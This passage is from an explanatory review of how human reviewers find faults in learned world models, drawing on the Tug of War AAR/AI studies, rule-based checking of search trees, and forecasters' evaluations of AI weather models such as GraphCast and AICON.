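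Time is another possible explanation, because the structured group spent significantly longer on both decisions (p = 0.025 and p = 0.013). Khanna and colleagues don't report how many minutes each group spent, so readers can't calculate recall per minute. The unstructured group had up to 40 minutes for each decision but on average chose to stop sooner. Telling them to keep looking for half an hour might have produced some of the same benefit. Time probably doesn't explain everything, since the structured group must have spent part of the extra time answering more questions about twice as many reports.

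Participants did not seem to find the extra effort much of a burden. They rated their workload on five scales from a standard NASA questionnaire, such as mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and their ratings did not differ significantly between the groups on any scale. Khanna and colleagues had expected the review to feel like more work. However, 14 of the 65 participants did not fill in the questionnaire, and a modest difference could easily go undetected in a sample of 51.

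Part of the gap may also come from the scoring. People in the structured group wrote three answers about each problem, while those in the unstructured group wrote one description. More text gives a scorer more chances to find a match with a listed fault. The format of a report would also have revealed the reviewer's group, so the scorers could hardly have judged it blind. Neither problem affects the point for location in the same way, because a click is either in the right place or not. Separate results for location and description would show how much these problems matter.

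### How far the result carries

The comparison between the groups is more trustworthy than the levels of recall, because some features of the experiment made the task easier than a real review. Besides the exaggerated faults and the trimmed trees, participants knew that the agent would lose and that their job was to find problems. They also did not have to choose which decisions to examine, because the researchers had picked two with known faults. Tabatabai and colleagues make the same point about the group's earlier studies. A real user has to work out which decisions in a long series deserve attention.

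Other features of the experiment made the task harder. Khanna and colleagues think the two-hour limit lowered both recall and precision. Participants had only just learned Tug of War and never played it, and the researcher would not answer when they asked whether something they had found was really a problem. People who had worked with an agent for months might find many more of its faults. They might also gain less from being told how to search, as the experienced student in the earlier study claimed, or gain more because they could answer the questions better. The experiment did not compare levels of expertise, so it did not test these possibilities.

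The slightly higher recall for the transition function than for the evaluation function is not good evidence that faults in a world model are easier to find than faults in an evaluation. The published list seems to swap the type labels of faults 8 and 10. If the analysis used those labels, correcting them could remove the difference. In the structured group, it would disappear if recall were 12.5 percentage points higher on fault 10 than on fault 8. The mistake may be only in the write-up, since a figure caption also misnumbers a fault, giving the number 10 to one that the list numbers 4. Either way, the structured group did roughly three times as well on both types.

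### Later studies

As of December 2026, neither the Oregon State group nor anyone else appears to have published a replication of the experiment. At the end of 2021, the university reported that the project's leaders were looking for partners to validate the approach further. XAITK's page for the group's software, *After Action Review for AI (AARfAI)*, describes the benefits as "believed to be domain-independent". That is a reasonable hope, but the controlled evidence comes from one agent playing one game.

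Later work has used the procedure for other purposes. Tabatabai and colleagues built a tool that applies the review questions first to a whole game, then to single decisions and their search trees. They illustrated it with an imagined user but did not test it with real users. In a study in Dodge's dissertation, ten people used a version of AAR/AI to rank six agents that played a generalized form of tic-tac-toe. The researchers made the agents by altering a neural network. The participants ranked them well overall, but everyone used the review, so there was no comparison group. Ranking agents by quality also does not require finding any particular fault.

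*Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) proposes a related idea, an after-action explanation to help people and AI agents work as a team. It aims for mutual understanding between teammates and does not count the faults found. Penn State's *Middleware for Interactive XAI with Tree-based AI Performance Evaluation* (February 2024 to February 2026) is closer to the original work, since it set out to extend AAR/AI and the search-tree display to a simulated battle environment. In *MIXTAPE*, the project's software partner, Kitware, describes controlled user studies as part of the development, but no fault-finding results from them appear to have been published.

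*ASQ-IT* (2023), a study outside this line of work, tested another way for people to find faults in an agent. The researchers made a faulty driving agent by joining two agents, so that its behaviour changed after a trigger such as being below a car in a certain lane. Eight participants could query the agent's behaviour with the researchers' tool, and five saw a fixed summary of it. All 13 had taken a course in AI or machine learning, so they were not domain experts in the sense used here. The fault was in how the agent chose its actions, and the study did not use a structured review like AAR/AI. It therefore cannot confirm or contradict the Tug of War result.

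### Would several reviewers find the rest?

If one reviewer misses most of the faults, an obvious remedy is to ask several. Nobody has published the pooled recall of the Tug of War participants, but a simple calculation gives an idea of what to expect. Suppose each reviewer has the same chance r of finding each fault, and they work independently. The chance that n reviewers all miss a fault is (1 − r) multiplied by itself n times, so the share they find between them is

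pooled recall = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

Five reviewers with the structured group's recall of 0.233 would find 1 − 0.767⁵, or 73%, of the faults, compared with 34% for five with the unstructured group's recall. About three reviewers working without AAR/AI would find as many faults as one who used it.

These figures are too optimistic, because some faults are harder to find than others. Suppose any one reviewer has a 40% chance of finding each fault in one half and a 6.6% chance of finding each fault in the other. A single reviewer would still find 23.3% of the faults on average. Five reviewers together would find 92% of the easy faults but only 29% of the hard ones, or 61% overall.

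| Number of reviewers | Structured, all faults equally hard | Structured, half easy and half hard | Unstructured, all faults equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 23% | 8% |
| 3 | 55% | 48% | 22% |
| 5 | 73% | 61% | 34% |
| 10 | 93% | 74% | 57% |

The split between easy and hard faults is invented, but any difference in difficulty lowers the share of faults that reviewers find together. After the first few reviewers have found the easy faults, later reviewers mostly find them again. A team would need nine reviewers to find 90% of the faults if all were equally hard, and 24 with this mixture. Reviewers who tend to miss the same faults would together find even fewer, which is a real possibility when they have all taken the same tutorial.

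Pooling also produces many reports that someone has to sort. Five people filing at the structured group's rate would produce about 66 reports, which in the mixed case would earn credit for about six of the ten faults. The rest would include repeats, incomplete descriptions, false alarms and perhaps some real faults that were not on the list. Someone who knows the rules of Tug of War could check many of these reports fairly quickly, but in a domain without such clear rules, checking could easily take longer than the reviews.

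## Which search strategies find real faults?

Players in the structured group of the Tug of War experiment could use their own words to label each problem they reported, and the web page logged their clicks. The labels and clicks are probably the best record of how people without machine-learning training search a learned world model. Khanna and colleagues sorted the labels into eight categories. Labels about the AI's reasoning, counting, and the game itself were associated with higher scores.

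### Three ways of reading a search tree

Labels about the AI's reasoning, such as "health prediction" or "incorrect decision", had the strongest correlation with a person's score (r = 0.535, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). The click logs suggest that some people who used these labels went through the tree in order, much as programmers check code line by line. P119, for example, looked at each predicted state at the second level in turn, opening the branches beyond any state that seemed wrong before returning to the second level to continue. This search led to a report labelled "bad decisions".

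A reviewer on such a walk looks for a step that doesn't follow from the one before. P120 noticed that the agent had added a baneling while assuming the opponent would save its money, yet the predicted chance of success stayed at 98%. This was reasonable to question, but it may not be a fault, since one more baneling might add very little when the agent is already almost certain to win.

Labels about counting had a correlation of 0.504. These reviewers seem to have checked the numbers on the display. P128 reported a total of nine marines where the game area showed only six, a mismatch that anyone could spot without knowing much about strategy. P104 made a harder check, of a predicted fight in which the agent's side lost three marines and a baneling while the enemy lost a single baneling. P104 thought this did not add up, but the losses may have been possible, because banelings are strong against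 marines and fights involve some chance.

The correlation was 0.455 for labels about the game. P137 saw that the enemy's bottom base had little health in one state and full health in the next, which matches one of the ten listed faults. P111 compared two predictions for a lane where nothing relevant had changed and found three more marines alive in one of them. When asked why, P111 could only call it "a misprediction", but still identified where the problem was and what the number should have been. P111 scored 12 out of 20 points, compared with an average of about 4.7 in the structured group.

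The ten published faults give some idea of what each kind of check can catch. A reviewer could catch six of them by checking one predicted state, and the purchases that led to it, against the rules of the game. Catching the healing base requires comparing a state with the one before it. The other three show up only when the reviewer compares branches. For example, three predictions have identical top-lane purchases but different numbers of marines in that lane.

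None of this shows that a strategy caused anyone's success. People wrote a label when they reported a problem, so a good label may reflect that they already understood the fault. Half the points were for describing the fault, so clear writers would tend to produce both better labels and higher scores. The same kind of label also came from people with very different results. Someone with 14 points wrote "winning percentage", and someone with five wrote "bad prediction".

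Roughly half the labels about the game also belonged to one of the other two categories, so the three categories don't represent separate groups of searchers. The order of the three correlations could also easily be due to chance, because with 33 people the 95% confidence intervals are about 0.23 to 0.74 for the highest and 0.13 to 0.69 for the lowest.

It is also unclear what the researchers correlated. A figure caption describes it as "the scores in each categorization scheme" against the total score. If that means the points people earned under each kind of label, some correlation is built in, because those points are part of the total. If it means the number of labels, people who filed more reports had more chances to score. The number of reports can't be the whole explanation, though, since the other five categories had small negative correlations. To settle the matter, researchers would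 have to assign people to a strategy and compare the results.

### Which decisions to open first

A full game of Tug of War can contain 40 decisions, each with its own search tree, so a reviewer has to choose where to look.

In a 2021 case study by Lam and colleagues, five developers and designers of a game-playing agent worked together for about four hours over several sessions to find as many of its faults as they could. They had the agent play many games and kept 13 that it lost, assuming that reasoning errors had contributed to the losses.

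Examining early decisions was unproductive. The predicted chance of winning was about the same for most purchases, because a strong agent can recover from a bad opening, and the states contained little to check. The group had more success with decisions just before a sudden drop in the predicted chance of winning, since a drop may mean that the agent has just made a mistake. It also had more success with decisions where the predicted chance of winning jumped up and down from one candidate purchase to the next. The interface plotted the estimates for the 20 candidates in order, so a reviewer could spot these jumps before opening the tree.

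Software could make part of this choice. Lam and colleagues mention a published measure called criticality, which is based on the gap between the value of the best action and the average value of all the actions. If four purchases have predicted winning chances of 90%, 85%, 30% and 15%, the average is 55% and the gap is 35 points. If all four are at 98%, the gap is zero and it hardly matters which one is chosen. More simply, the replay tool in *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* marks decision points on the timeline so that a user can jump to moments when the AI's behaviour shifted.

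Working this way, the developers found the healing base and the game that continued after a base was destroyed. They also found that an opponent had immortals but no building to produce them, and that two purchases in the top lane led to different numbers of marines in the bottom lane. In another tree, two nearly identical lines of play ended in similar states, but the agent predicted a win by destroying the top base in one and the bottom base in the other.

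The main weakness of these signals is that they come from the agent's own evaluation function, which is also under review. If that function is confidently wrong throughout a game, there is no sudden drop to notice. A drop can also occur without any fault, after an unlucky fight or a surprising purchase by the opponent. Lam and colleagues don't report how many decisions the group opened without finding a fault, or how well picking decisions at random would have worked, so the advice rests on the experience of five people who had built the system.

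### From one bad prediction to a systematic fault

Most of the faults the developers found had a simple general description, such as "a base gained health". Once a reviewer has described a fault this way, a script can search for other instances. The group wrote a script that looked for rising base health in every state of every tree from six lost games. In four of the six, the agent had predicted a rise shortly before it lost, and some of the predicted rises were larger than 10%.

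The script turned one odd prediction into good evidence of a systematic fault. It did not establish that the fault contributed to the losses, because the group ran it only on lost games, and the same predictions might be just as common in games that the agent won.

A general description can also be wrong, so a reviewer needs a way to test it. Some evidence on how people do this comes from *ASQ-IT*, the study of a driving agent with a planted fault in its choice of actions. In the main task, the agent tried to hit other cars once it was in the second lane with another car below it on the screen. Eight students with training in AI could request clips that met conditions they specified, while another five had a fixed set of 40 clips ranked by importance.

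One student with the query tool guessed the trigger after watching two clips. The student then requested clips that fitted the guess. The student also requested clips in which the agent was above a car in any lane, to see whether the lane mattered. The second request was more useful because it could have proved the guess wrong.

Before checking their guesses, students with the fixed set of clips averaged 2 points out of 3, and the query group averaged 1. Afterwards the query group led by 1.9 to 1.4, and had watched fewer clips. Three of the five students with the fixed set had dropped the correct answer for a vaguer one, and several complained that they couldn't get the clips they needed to confirm or reject an idea. The difference in scores could well be chance, since the groups had only eight and five students. The complaint still seems reasonable, and it would apply equally to someone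 reviewing a search tree that shows only a few branches.

In *Where World Models Break*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) automated the search for valid starting conditions that make a learned world model predict badly. Their main test used a simulated pushing task with 12,016 possible starting conditions, of which each search could try 64. Random search found an error above a set threshold in 10.9% of runs. A standard method, which uses the results so far to estimate where large errors are likely, did so in 40.6%. Their own method also takes the worst cases found so far and changes one setting at a time, and succeeded in 54.7%. Its lead over the standard method may be due to chance (p = 0.061), but both did far better than random search.

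Shi and colleagues then tested conditions right next to the worst cases. Errors there were about twice as large as around the comparison cases, so the bad predictions came in clusters. A human reviewer who finds one bad prediction could likewise vary one thing about the situation before moving elsewhere in the tree. But the program compares each prediction with the real outcome from a simulator, which a reviewer can't get from a search tree. The researchers also found that changing one setting at a time helps less when there are few settings or they are all alike.

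### Writing rules and running them over every prediction

Users can check an invariant such as "a base never regains health" without a record of what really happened. In *Beyond Value* (2022), Lam and colleagues built a system that lets a user write such rules and check them against all of an agent's predictions in a game. They adapted it from CheckList, a method for testing language software in which a tester writes one template and the computer generates many test sentences from it. Their system has three classes of rule.

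| Class | What the rule compares | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Static | Values within one predicted state | An immortal stands in a lane with no building to produce it |
| Transition | A state and the state predicted to follow it | A base gains health |
| Symmetry | A prediction and a second one made from a mirrored input | Swapping the two lanes changes the number of marines |

To check the health of the enemy's top base, a user chooses the transition class and writes:

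`outputState.enemyHealthTop - inputState.enemyHealthTop > 5.0`

The input state is the earlier one, and the output state is the one predicted for 30 seconds later. The expression describes a violation, so every match is a suspected fault.

1. The system takes the agent's search trees from a database, where it has stored each state with its action and the predicted next state.
2. For each of these pairs of states, it subtracts the earlier health from the later health.
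3. It keeps the pairs where the result is more than five.
4. A bar chart shows the number of matches at each decision. The user clicks on a bar to open that tree, with the matching states highlighted in yellow.

A predicted change from 1,200 to 1,260 counts as a match, but one from 1,991 to 1,994 doesn't because it falls within the five-point tolerance. That tolerance is 0.25% of a full base's 2,000 points, enough to exclude tiny fluctuations in the network's output.

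Checking a symmetry rule takes an extra step, because the mirrored situation never occurred in the game. The system swaps the lanes or the players in a stored state and its actions, runs the agent's learned functions again and compares the two results. If the transition function predicts four marines in the top lane but only three in the bottom lane after the swap, at least one prediction must be wrong, even if nobody knows which.

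Some of the agent's developers tried the system on one lost game, which had 29 decisions and 103,520 predicted transitions.

| What the rule matched | Matches | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| The enemy's top base gains health | 26,540 | Almost every decision except the first two |
| The agent's own top base gains health | 2,403 | Five decisions |
| The enemy's bottom base loses health although the agent has no buildings in that lane | 6,311 | The first five decisions |
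| An immortal appears without a building | 663 | Three decisions, with 611 matches at the last one |
| A baneling appears without a building | 2 | The second decision |

The first rule matched about a quarter of all predicted transitions, though all 26,540 matches may come from a single systematic fault. The developers thought a lack of training data explained several of the results. For example, the agent rarely buys immortals but often buys the cheaper banelings, which would explain the difference between the last two rows. The developers did not retrain the agent to test this.

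These counts suggest that skipping the opening, as advised earlier, could miss faults. The developers who read trees by eye found little in early decisions, but all 6,311 matches for one rule were in the first five. The developers were guided by the chance of winning, which barely varied at that stage. Some of the 6,311 matches may be trivial, because the rule has no tolerance and would count a predicted loss of half a health point.

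### What newcomers to the game wrote

Lam and colleagues also asked seven graduate students to write rules. The students knew reinforcement learning, which was used to train the agent, but not the game. After a 30-minute tutorial, they spent the rest of a two-hour session writing as many rules as they could, with a sheet of examples for reference.

The students wrote 126 rules. The researchers judged 98 to be sound, meaning that any violation must be a fault. Another 12 usually hold in the game, so a violation would be worth investigating. The remaining 16 were wrong because a student had misunderstood something. The 110 usable rules fell into four categories.

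| Category | Rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 61 | A player whose base has no health left cannot win |
| Symmetry | 22 | Swapping the lanes should swap the predicted health of the bases |
| Range | 20 | A base's health must lie between 0 and 2,000 |
| One-way change | 7 | A base's health never rises |

About two thirds of the usable rules were original, and some were of kinds the researchers had not thought of. That is a good result for people with half an hour's training in the game, but nearly all the rules follow from its basic mechanics. Only one concerned which troops beat which. Under that rule, the enemy's base should lose health if the agent has banelings and the enemy has bought no immortals. An experienced player might have contributed much more about how fights usually go, where faults of judgement would appear.

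The students also differed in how varied their rules were. Participant 2 wrote 41 usable rules, more than anyone else, but concentrated on the limits of a few values and on variations of earlier rules. After writing a rule that the enemy wins if the agent's top base falls, this student wrote seven more with almost the same structure. Participant 6 wrote only 13 rules but covered ten of the researchers' 15 finer categories, compared with an average of 6.7.

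A person's time seems better spent writing different kinds of rules than variations of one rule, because a computer could produce the variations from templates, as Lam and colleagues suggest. The variations are still worth running because their results can differ widely. In the developers' game, the rule about rising health matched about 11 times as often for one base as for another, and the rule about missing buildings matched 663 times for immortals and twice for banelings. A reviewer who had tried only banelings might have concluded that the model had mostly learned the connection between troops and buildings.

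The researchers counted and classified the students' rules but had no list of known faults to score them against, so they could not measure what share of the faults the rules would catch. Sound rules don't guarantee that a reviewer will find many faults. For example, forty rules about the limits of base health would reveal no faults if the model always kept health within those limits.

### When a broken rule is not a fault

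About one in eight of the students' rules was wrong, and a violation of a wrong rule isn't evidence of a fault in the model. A correct rule can also miss faults if it requires an exact value. One of the study's example rules flags states in which a base has exactly zero health and the agent still predicts some chance of winning. In the similar fault from the 2021 case study, the predicted health was only approximately zero, so a rule written this way might have missed it.

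It is harder still to know when a rule applies to a physical system. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates*, propose four conditions for tests of learned physics simulators. The rule must have a physical or software reason. It must still apply to any input the test has changed. The two outputs must remain comparable. Finally, the tolerance must be larger than the measurement error. The researchers tried these conditions on trained models, without human reviewers.

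Li and colleagues examined a model of fluid flowing past a cylinder. Mirroring the input should mirror the flow, but only if the channel and the grid of points used in the calculation are symmetrical. The symmetry was only approximate, so they treated violations as a sign of how the model performs on unfamiliar input, not as proof of a fault. They postponed judgement on whether the model conserved fluid, because the reference data did not pass that check perfectly either. For a model of air flowing round a wing, they rejected a rule that holds only for fluids that can't be compressed.

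They also found that a rule can be true and still detect no faults. They planted ten faults in a model and ran their rules on it. Conservation rules caught some of the faults and symmetry rules caught others. A third rule, that renumbering the grid points should change nothing, caught none of the ten, because none of the faults depended on the numbering.

### Tests that scientists write for larger models

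Recent work on weather and robotics also turns expert knowledge into tests. The people writing these tests are mostly researchers who know machine learning, so they are not domain experts in the sense used here, but a domain expert could suggest similar rules.

Some of the rules are as simple as those of Tug of War. *WP-MIP* (2026), a project that compares weather models, gives negative precipitation as an example of a physically impossible prediction, and at least one published study has found it in AI forecasts. For video predictions of robots at work, *MiraBench* (2026) checks whether objects persist and whether contact has the right effects. Neither check requires a record of what happened. The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) notes that violations of such rules often don't show up in scores that measure error one step at a time, yet can be catastrophic for planning. The healing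 base is an example, because either state can look reasonable until someone compares the two.

Checking a forecast against most physical rules requires a point of comparison. *PhysMetrics.Weather* (Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues, 2026) applies nine tests to ten-day forecasts started on each day of 2020. The total mass of dry air should stay constant over the ten days. The mass of water vapour can change through evaporation and rain, so the paper compares its trend with the trend in ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that many of the models learned from.

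The AI weather model Pangu-Weather lost about 0.27% of its water per day over the ten days relative to ERA5, while GraphCast gained about 0.18%. NeuralGCM, which combines a neural network with a conventional physics solver, drifted by only 0.02%. HRES, a conventional model that forecasters already trust, lost about 0.10% a day, so a rule against any drift would reject it. ERA5 also has small imbalances of its own.

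Following a rule too closely can also indicate a fault. The pressure and temperature of a column of air are normally close to balance, with small departures in the reference data, ERA5. The AI forecasts became more balanced than ERA5 as they went on, which Kasteleyn and colleagues think is because the models smooth away fine detail. A reviewer who looked only for violations would mistake this for an improvement.

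Another strategy is to change one thing and check what else changes. *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) gave four AI weather models perfect values for temperature, wind or pressure partway through a 60-day forecast. It then checked whether each model used the correction to improve its other variables, as real physics would require. The four models differed widely. Two models built for general use spread the correction sensibly, even in the tropics, where scientists had long assumed that this mostly fails. The same approach would work in a game, where a reviewer could add one building to a state and ask which other numbers should change.

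People may not need to write every test. In *Agent2World* (2025), one AI agent writes tests from a description of an environment and another tries out tasks in the world model. The world models there are ordinary code, which makes them easier to repair than a trained network. Someone also has to describe the environment's rules first, which a domain expert could do.

### Who did the searching

The Tug of War studies used different people for different kinds of search.

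| Study | Reviewers | Knowledge of the game | Machine-learning knowledge | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khanna and colleagues, 2022 | 65 strategy-game players | At least ten hours of similar games, plus a tutorial | No courses | Reading parts of two trees |
| Lam and colleagues, 2021 | Five developers and designers | Had built the system around it | Expert | Choosing decisions and reading trees, then a script |
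| Lam and colleagues, 2022, case study | Some of the agent's developers | Had worked on it before | Expert | Writing rules |
| Lam and colleagues, 2022, user study | Seven graduate students | A 30-minute tutorial | A course in reinforcement learning | Writing rules |

No study varied knowledge of the game and knowledge of machine learning separately. The people with no AI courses read trees, while everyone who wrote rules had training in AI. If rule-writing looks more productive, the reason could be the method, the training, or the fact that a computer checks 100,000 predictions faster than a person can. Only the first study had a list of known faults, so the studies have no common score. A fair comparison would give the same agent to people with and without each kind of knowledge, and have some people in every group read trees while others write rules. Anyone who found the rule language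 difficult could write in plain English for someone else to translate.

The closest thing to such a comparison comes from research on language models. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) asked five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had used such services to write criteria for judging a language model's answers, and had five language models do the same. The experts used their training to set specific standards, such as one dietitian's requirement that recommended cereals have less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar. The lay users cared more about clear layout and plain wording, and the language models' criteria mostly restated the request. The researchers did not count how many errors each set of criteria would catch.

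The timing of the experts' contributions may matter for world models too. The experts produced much of their specialized material after reading the request but before seeing any answers. Once they saw the answers, all the groups moved towards criteria based on what those answers contained. A team that wants rules from a domain expert might therefore do well to collect them before showing the expert any of the model's predictions.

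## What do weather forecasters notice when they review learned weather models?

Forecasters have reviewed AI weather models at a yearly American experiment since 2024 and at the German weather service since 2025. Both groups noted that the forecasts were too smooth. Weak disturbances tended to vanish, and the models often underpredicted strong winds and heavy rain. These reviews show what experienced people notice in a model they may have to rely on at work, but we can't calculate recall from them to compare with the 23% and 8% from Tug of War, because nobody had a list of the models' true faults.

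### How an AI weather model makes a forecast

An AI weather model predicts the atmosphere a few hours ahead, then starts the next step from that prediction. Germany's weather service, Deutscher Wetterdienst (DWD), has used one, AICON, operationally since March 2026. As Göcke, Jacob and colleagues explain in *AICON* (2026), it predicts the state of the atmosphere three hours ahead from the current state and the state three hours ago. A state includes temperature, wind, humidity and pressure at about 2.9 million points around the globe, each at 13 heights. A seven-day forecast takes 56 steps, and errors in each step carry into the next. The model learned from a reconstruction of past weather, whereas a conventional model calculates the next state from the equations of physics.

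Forecasters are well suited to reviewing learned weather models because these models produce the same kinds of maps that forecasters read every day. They can compare a learned model's forecast with a conventional model's, and within days compare both with the actual weather. The players who reviewed the Tug of War agent had no second model for comparison.

### The 2024 review in Oklahoma

The US weather agency NOAA runs the Hazardous Weather Testbed in Norman, Oklahoma, where staff and visitors spend five weeks each spring testing new tools for forecasting tornadoes, hail and damaging wind. In 2024 they assessed AI weather models for the first time. *Spring Forecasting Experiment 2024* (Clark, Jirak and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 160 participants in the experiment as a whole, 68 of them remote. They included forecasters, researchers, model developers, university faculty and graduate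 students. Some probably knew a good deal about machine learning and so were not domain experts in the sense used here. The published ratings don't separate the groups.

Participants compared three AI models with the Global Forecast System (GFS), NOAA's conventional global model. All four started from GFS data and predicted the weather seven days ahead. Participants mainly looked at maps of the wind and pressure pattern about 5.5 km up, where forecasters look for troughs, the dips in the flow that can set off storms. They could also check temperature, wind and pressure near the ground. They could judge the forecasts against the GFS analysis, an estimate of the atmosphere's actual state.

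| Model | Developer | Average rating | Compared with the GFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFS | NOAA | 6.5 | – |
| GraphCast | Google | 5.8 | No significant difference |
| Pangu-Weather | Huawei | 5.4 | Significantly lower |
| FourCastNet v2 | NVIDIA | 5.1 | Significantly lower |

The AI models often predicted the large-scale pattern well. In one case all three correctly placed a strong trough over Wisconsin a week ahead, as did the GFS. The AI models did worse with smaller, weaker troughs, which they often smoothed away. Participants noticed this especially in the second half of the experiment, when weaker weather systems replaced the strong ones of early May. On days when a subtle feature triggered the storms, the AI forecasts gave little guidance.

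Participants had the same complaint about rainfall maps. GraphCast was the only one of the AI models that predicted rain, and participants rated its rainfall forecasts significantly lower than those of the GFS. It spread rain too broadly and generally missed the areas of heavy rain. The GFS often put heavy rain in the wrong place at this range, but participants still preferred it because it showed that heavy rain was possible. They were judging how useful a forecast would be to someone preparing for severe weather, rather than how accurate each number was.

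Participants also commented on vertical profiles of temperature and moisture but did not rate them. They found the profiles physically realistic but too smooth to show some thin layers, such as the warm layer that can hold back thunderstorms. The smoothness had a simpler cause here, since the AI models supplied fewer vertical levels than the GFS.

The comparison may have slightly favoured the GFS, because its analysis combines observations with a short GFS forecast and so probably resembles the GFS in its level of detail. It is also unclear whether participants knew which model produced each forecast. Clark, Jirak and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Hazardous Weather Prediction in the 2024 NOAA Hazardous Weather Testbed*, mention hidden labels when discussing the conventional models, but not the AI models.

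### Why a smooth forecast can score well

Training can reward the smoothness that forecasters dislike. AICON, for example, was trained to reduce its mean squared error, the average squared difference between its predictions and what happened. Suppose 20 mm of rain will fall on one of two towns, each equally likely. A forecast that picks one town has an error of zero if it is right and 400 if it is wrong, because it is then off by 20 mm at both towns. Over many such days, its error averages 200. A forecast of 10 mm for both towns is always off by 10 mm at each, so its error is always 100, even though it describes weather that never happens.

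Small features become unpredictable sooner than large ones, so a model trained to reduce errors further ahead is more likely to blur them. Göcke and colleagues tested this by giving a coarse version of AICON extra training on eight-step (24-hour) forecasts, with errors penalized along the way. The resulting model had smaller errors than DWD's conventional model, ICON, for most upper-air variables in the northern hemisphere and the tropics. But the extra training had removed detail at scales below about 1,000 km. To keep that detail, the team trained the operational version only on single three-hour steps.

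Whether smoothness counts as a fault depends partly on what the forecast is for. A smooth map may be exactly right as an estimate of the average over possible outcomes, but it is wrong as a prediction of the next state, because the real atmosphere has sharp features somewhere. Unlike a base that regains health, no single smooth map breaks a rule, so a reviewer needs to know how much detail the weather usually has.

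### The 2025 review

*Spring Forecasting Experiment 2025*, a plan by Clark, Jirak and colleagues (2025), sets out the procedure for the following spring. Participants worked in three groups, each evaluating its own set of models and products. After a short tutorial, they rated the forecasts independently, with staff available for questions, and then discussed them. For the AI weather models, they looked at five points in time spread over the seventh day of the forecast.

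Harrison, Supinie and colleagues report in *Assessing the Skill and Sensitivity of AI-Generated Global NWP Emulators* that the web page hid the models' names. This removes an obvious source of bias, although an experienced participant might still recognize an AI forecast from its smoothness.

This time the AI models did much better. For forecasts started from GFS data, participants rated every AI model except Microsoft's Aurora above the GFS, and they rated Pangu-Weather highest. For those started from the European weather centre's data, they rated the centre's own AI model, AIFS, highest. Most of the others scored about the same as the centre's conventional model.

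GraphCast and Pangu-Weather had both averaged below the GFS a year earlier. The testbed used publicly available versions in both years, so improvements to the models probably don't explain much of the change. Hiding the names, different spring weather, or a different set of participants might have contributed. The reversal suggests that one season's ratings are not a stable measure of a model.

Aurora's forecasts were much smoother than the others and often had very weak winds, whichever data they started from. Little of this had shown up in the usual error scores. The 2025 plan cites tests in which Aurora beat the European centre's main conventional model at every range up to ten days. Those tests and the testbed covered different conditions, so their results don't contradict each other. Still, a forecaster choosing a model by its average error could have picked Aurora, the model participants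 liked least when it started from GFS data.

One comparison also shows how hard it is to attribute a bad forecast to the model. Participants looked at GraphCast forecasts started from European data and from GFS data. Those started from European data placed large weather systems more accurately and got their strength closer to reality, while those started from GFS data tended to have weaker jets, the narrow bands of strong wind high up. Both versions used the same network design trained on the same kind of past weather, so at least part of the weakness came from the starting data or from a mismatch between those data and the training data. NOAA later built its own AI model by training GraphCast further on NOAA data, and WeatherNation's *NOAA Deploys New Generation Of AI-Driven Global Weather Models* reports that this helped most when forecasts started from GFS data, which is consistent with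 a mismatch.

### What has happened since

NOAA does not appear to have published its 2026 ratings of AI weather models, though it scheduled an August talk on that spring's AI results (NOAA, 2026). The forecasting company OpenSnow has published one result about its own product, reporting in *StormNet ranks first outperforming Google and other models* that participants rated StormNet's severe-weather forecasts best for every day from three to seven. StormNet predicts hazards such as tornadoes and hail, so its high rating doesn't show whether a model's predicted atmosphere has faults.

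The 2024 ratings are a poor guide to how good AI models are now. Harrison, Jirak and Marsh (2026), in *Lessons Learned from the Development and Implementation of AI Forecast Guidance*, write from NOAA's severe-storm forecasting centre that fully AI-based models are beginning to outperform conventional ones. Hurricanes are a demanding test because a model that smooths too much makes them too weak. In the 2025 North Atlantic season, Google DeepMind's forecasts of both track and intensity beat most other available guidance, according to *New Publication* (2026), a notice from CIRA, a research institute that works with NOAA.

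### Near-daily review at the German weather service

The DWD forecasters who reviewed AICON were professionals in their domain, unlike the Tug of War players, and they reviewed it as part of their ordinary work. The model began running around the clock in September 2025, and forecasters assessed it almost every day until it became fully operational six months later, comparing it with ICON and with other conventional and AI models. DWD wanted them to learn how the model behaved and build trust in it, and its developers wanted their feedback.

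The forecasters concentrated on rain, temperature, wind and pressure in Germany and central Europe, mostly up to three days ahead. Overall, they found AICON about as good as ICON and useful in daily work. AICON usually put rain in the right place and in about the right amount. In a few of the more extreme situations it underestimated the rainfall maxima, but so did the other models in the comparison. It often reproduced local maxima, including those caused by mountains, though it sometimes exaggerated the effect of the terrain. It handled rain along weather fronts better than showers and thunderstorms. The forecasters also found that it tended to underestimate strong winds.

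The forecasters used no quantitative measures, so Göcke and colleagues give no numbers for these impressions. They also do not say how many forecasters took part or how often each problem came up. But they did test AICON against observations and other data, which gives some idea of whether the forecasters were right.

| What forecasters said | What the measurements showed |
|---|---|
| Fields are smoother than ICON's | Less variation than ICON at scales below about 250 km |
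| Tropical cyclones tend to be too weak | ICON made Typhoon Sinlaku too weak in April 2026, and AICON made it weaker still |
| Rain is about as good as ICON's | Similar overall, with AICON better at 24-hour totals for the first two days |
| Pressure is about as good as ICON's | AICON had trouble with surface pressure beyond about day two |

The measurements support the complaint about smoothness well, and they show the smoothness developing over time. During the first 24 hours of a forecast, small-scale variation in wind, temperature and humidity grew in ICON and shrank in AICON.

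The forecasters may not have been wrong about pressure, even though the measurements disagree with them. The measurements cover much larger regions, and most of the trouble came at or beyond the end of the period that forecasters usually checked. AICON has another fault outside that period. After about three days, it starts to produce absurdly heavy rain at isolated points along coasts, such as those of the Mediterranean. The fault recurs at the same points, and more points appear as the forecast continues. Anyone looking at a week-ahead rainfall map could probably see them, but reviewers can miss even a fault this obvious if they have no reason to open that map.

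### What these reviews can establish

The reviews are good at finding visible defects that recur and matter to users. Forecasters in Oklahoma and Germany looked at different models over different ranges, and both groups noticed smoothing. Smoothing also has a known cause in training, and DWD measured it directly. Together, these findings are strong evidence of a systematic fault, even though nobody measured what share of the forecasters' reports were correct.

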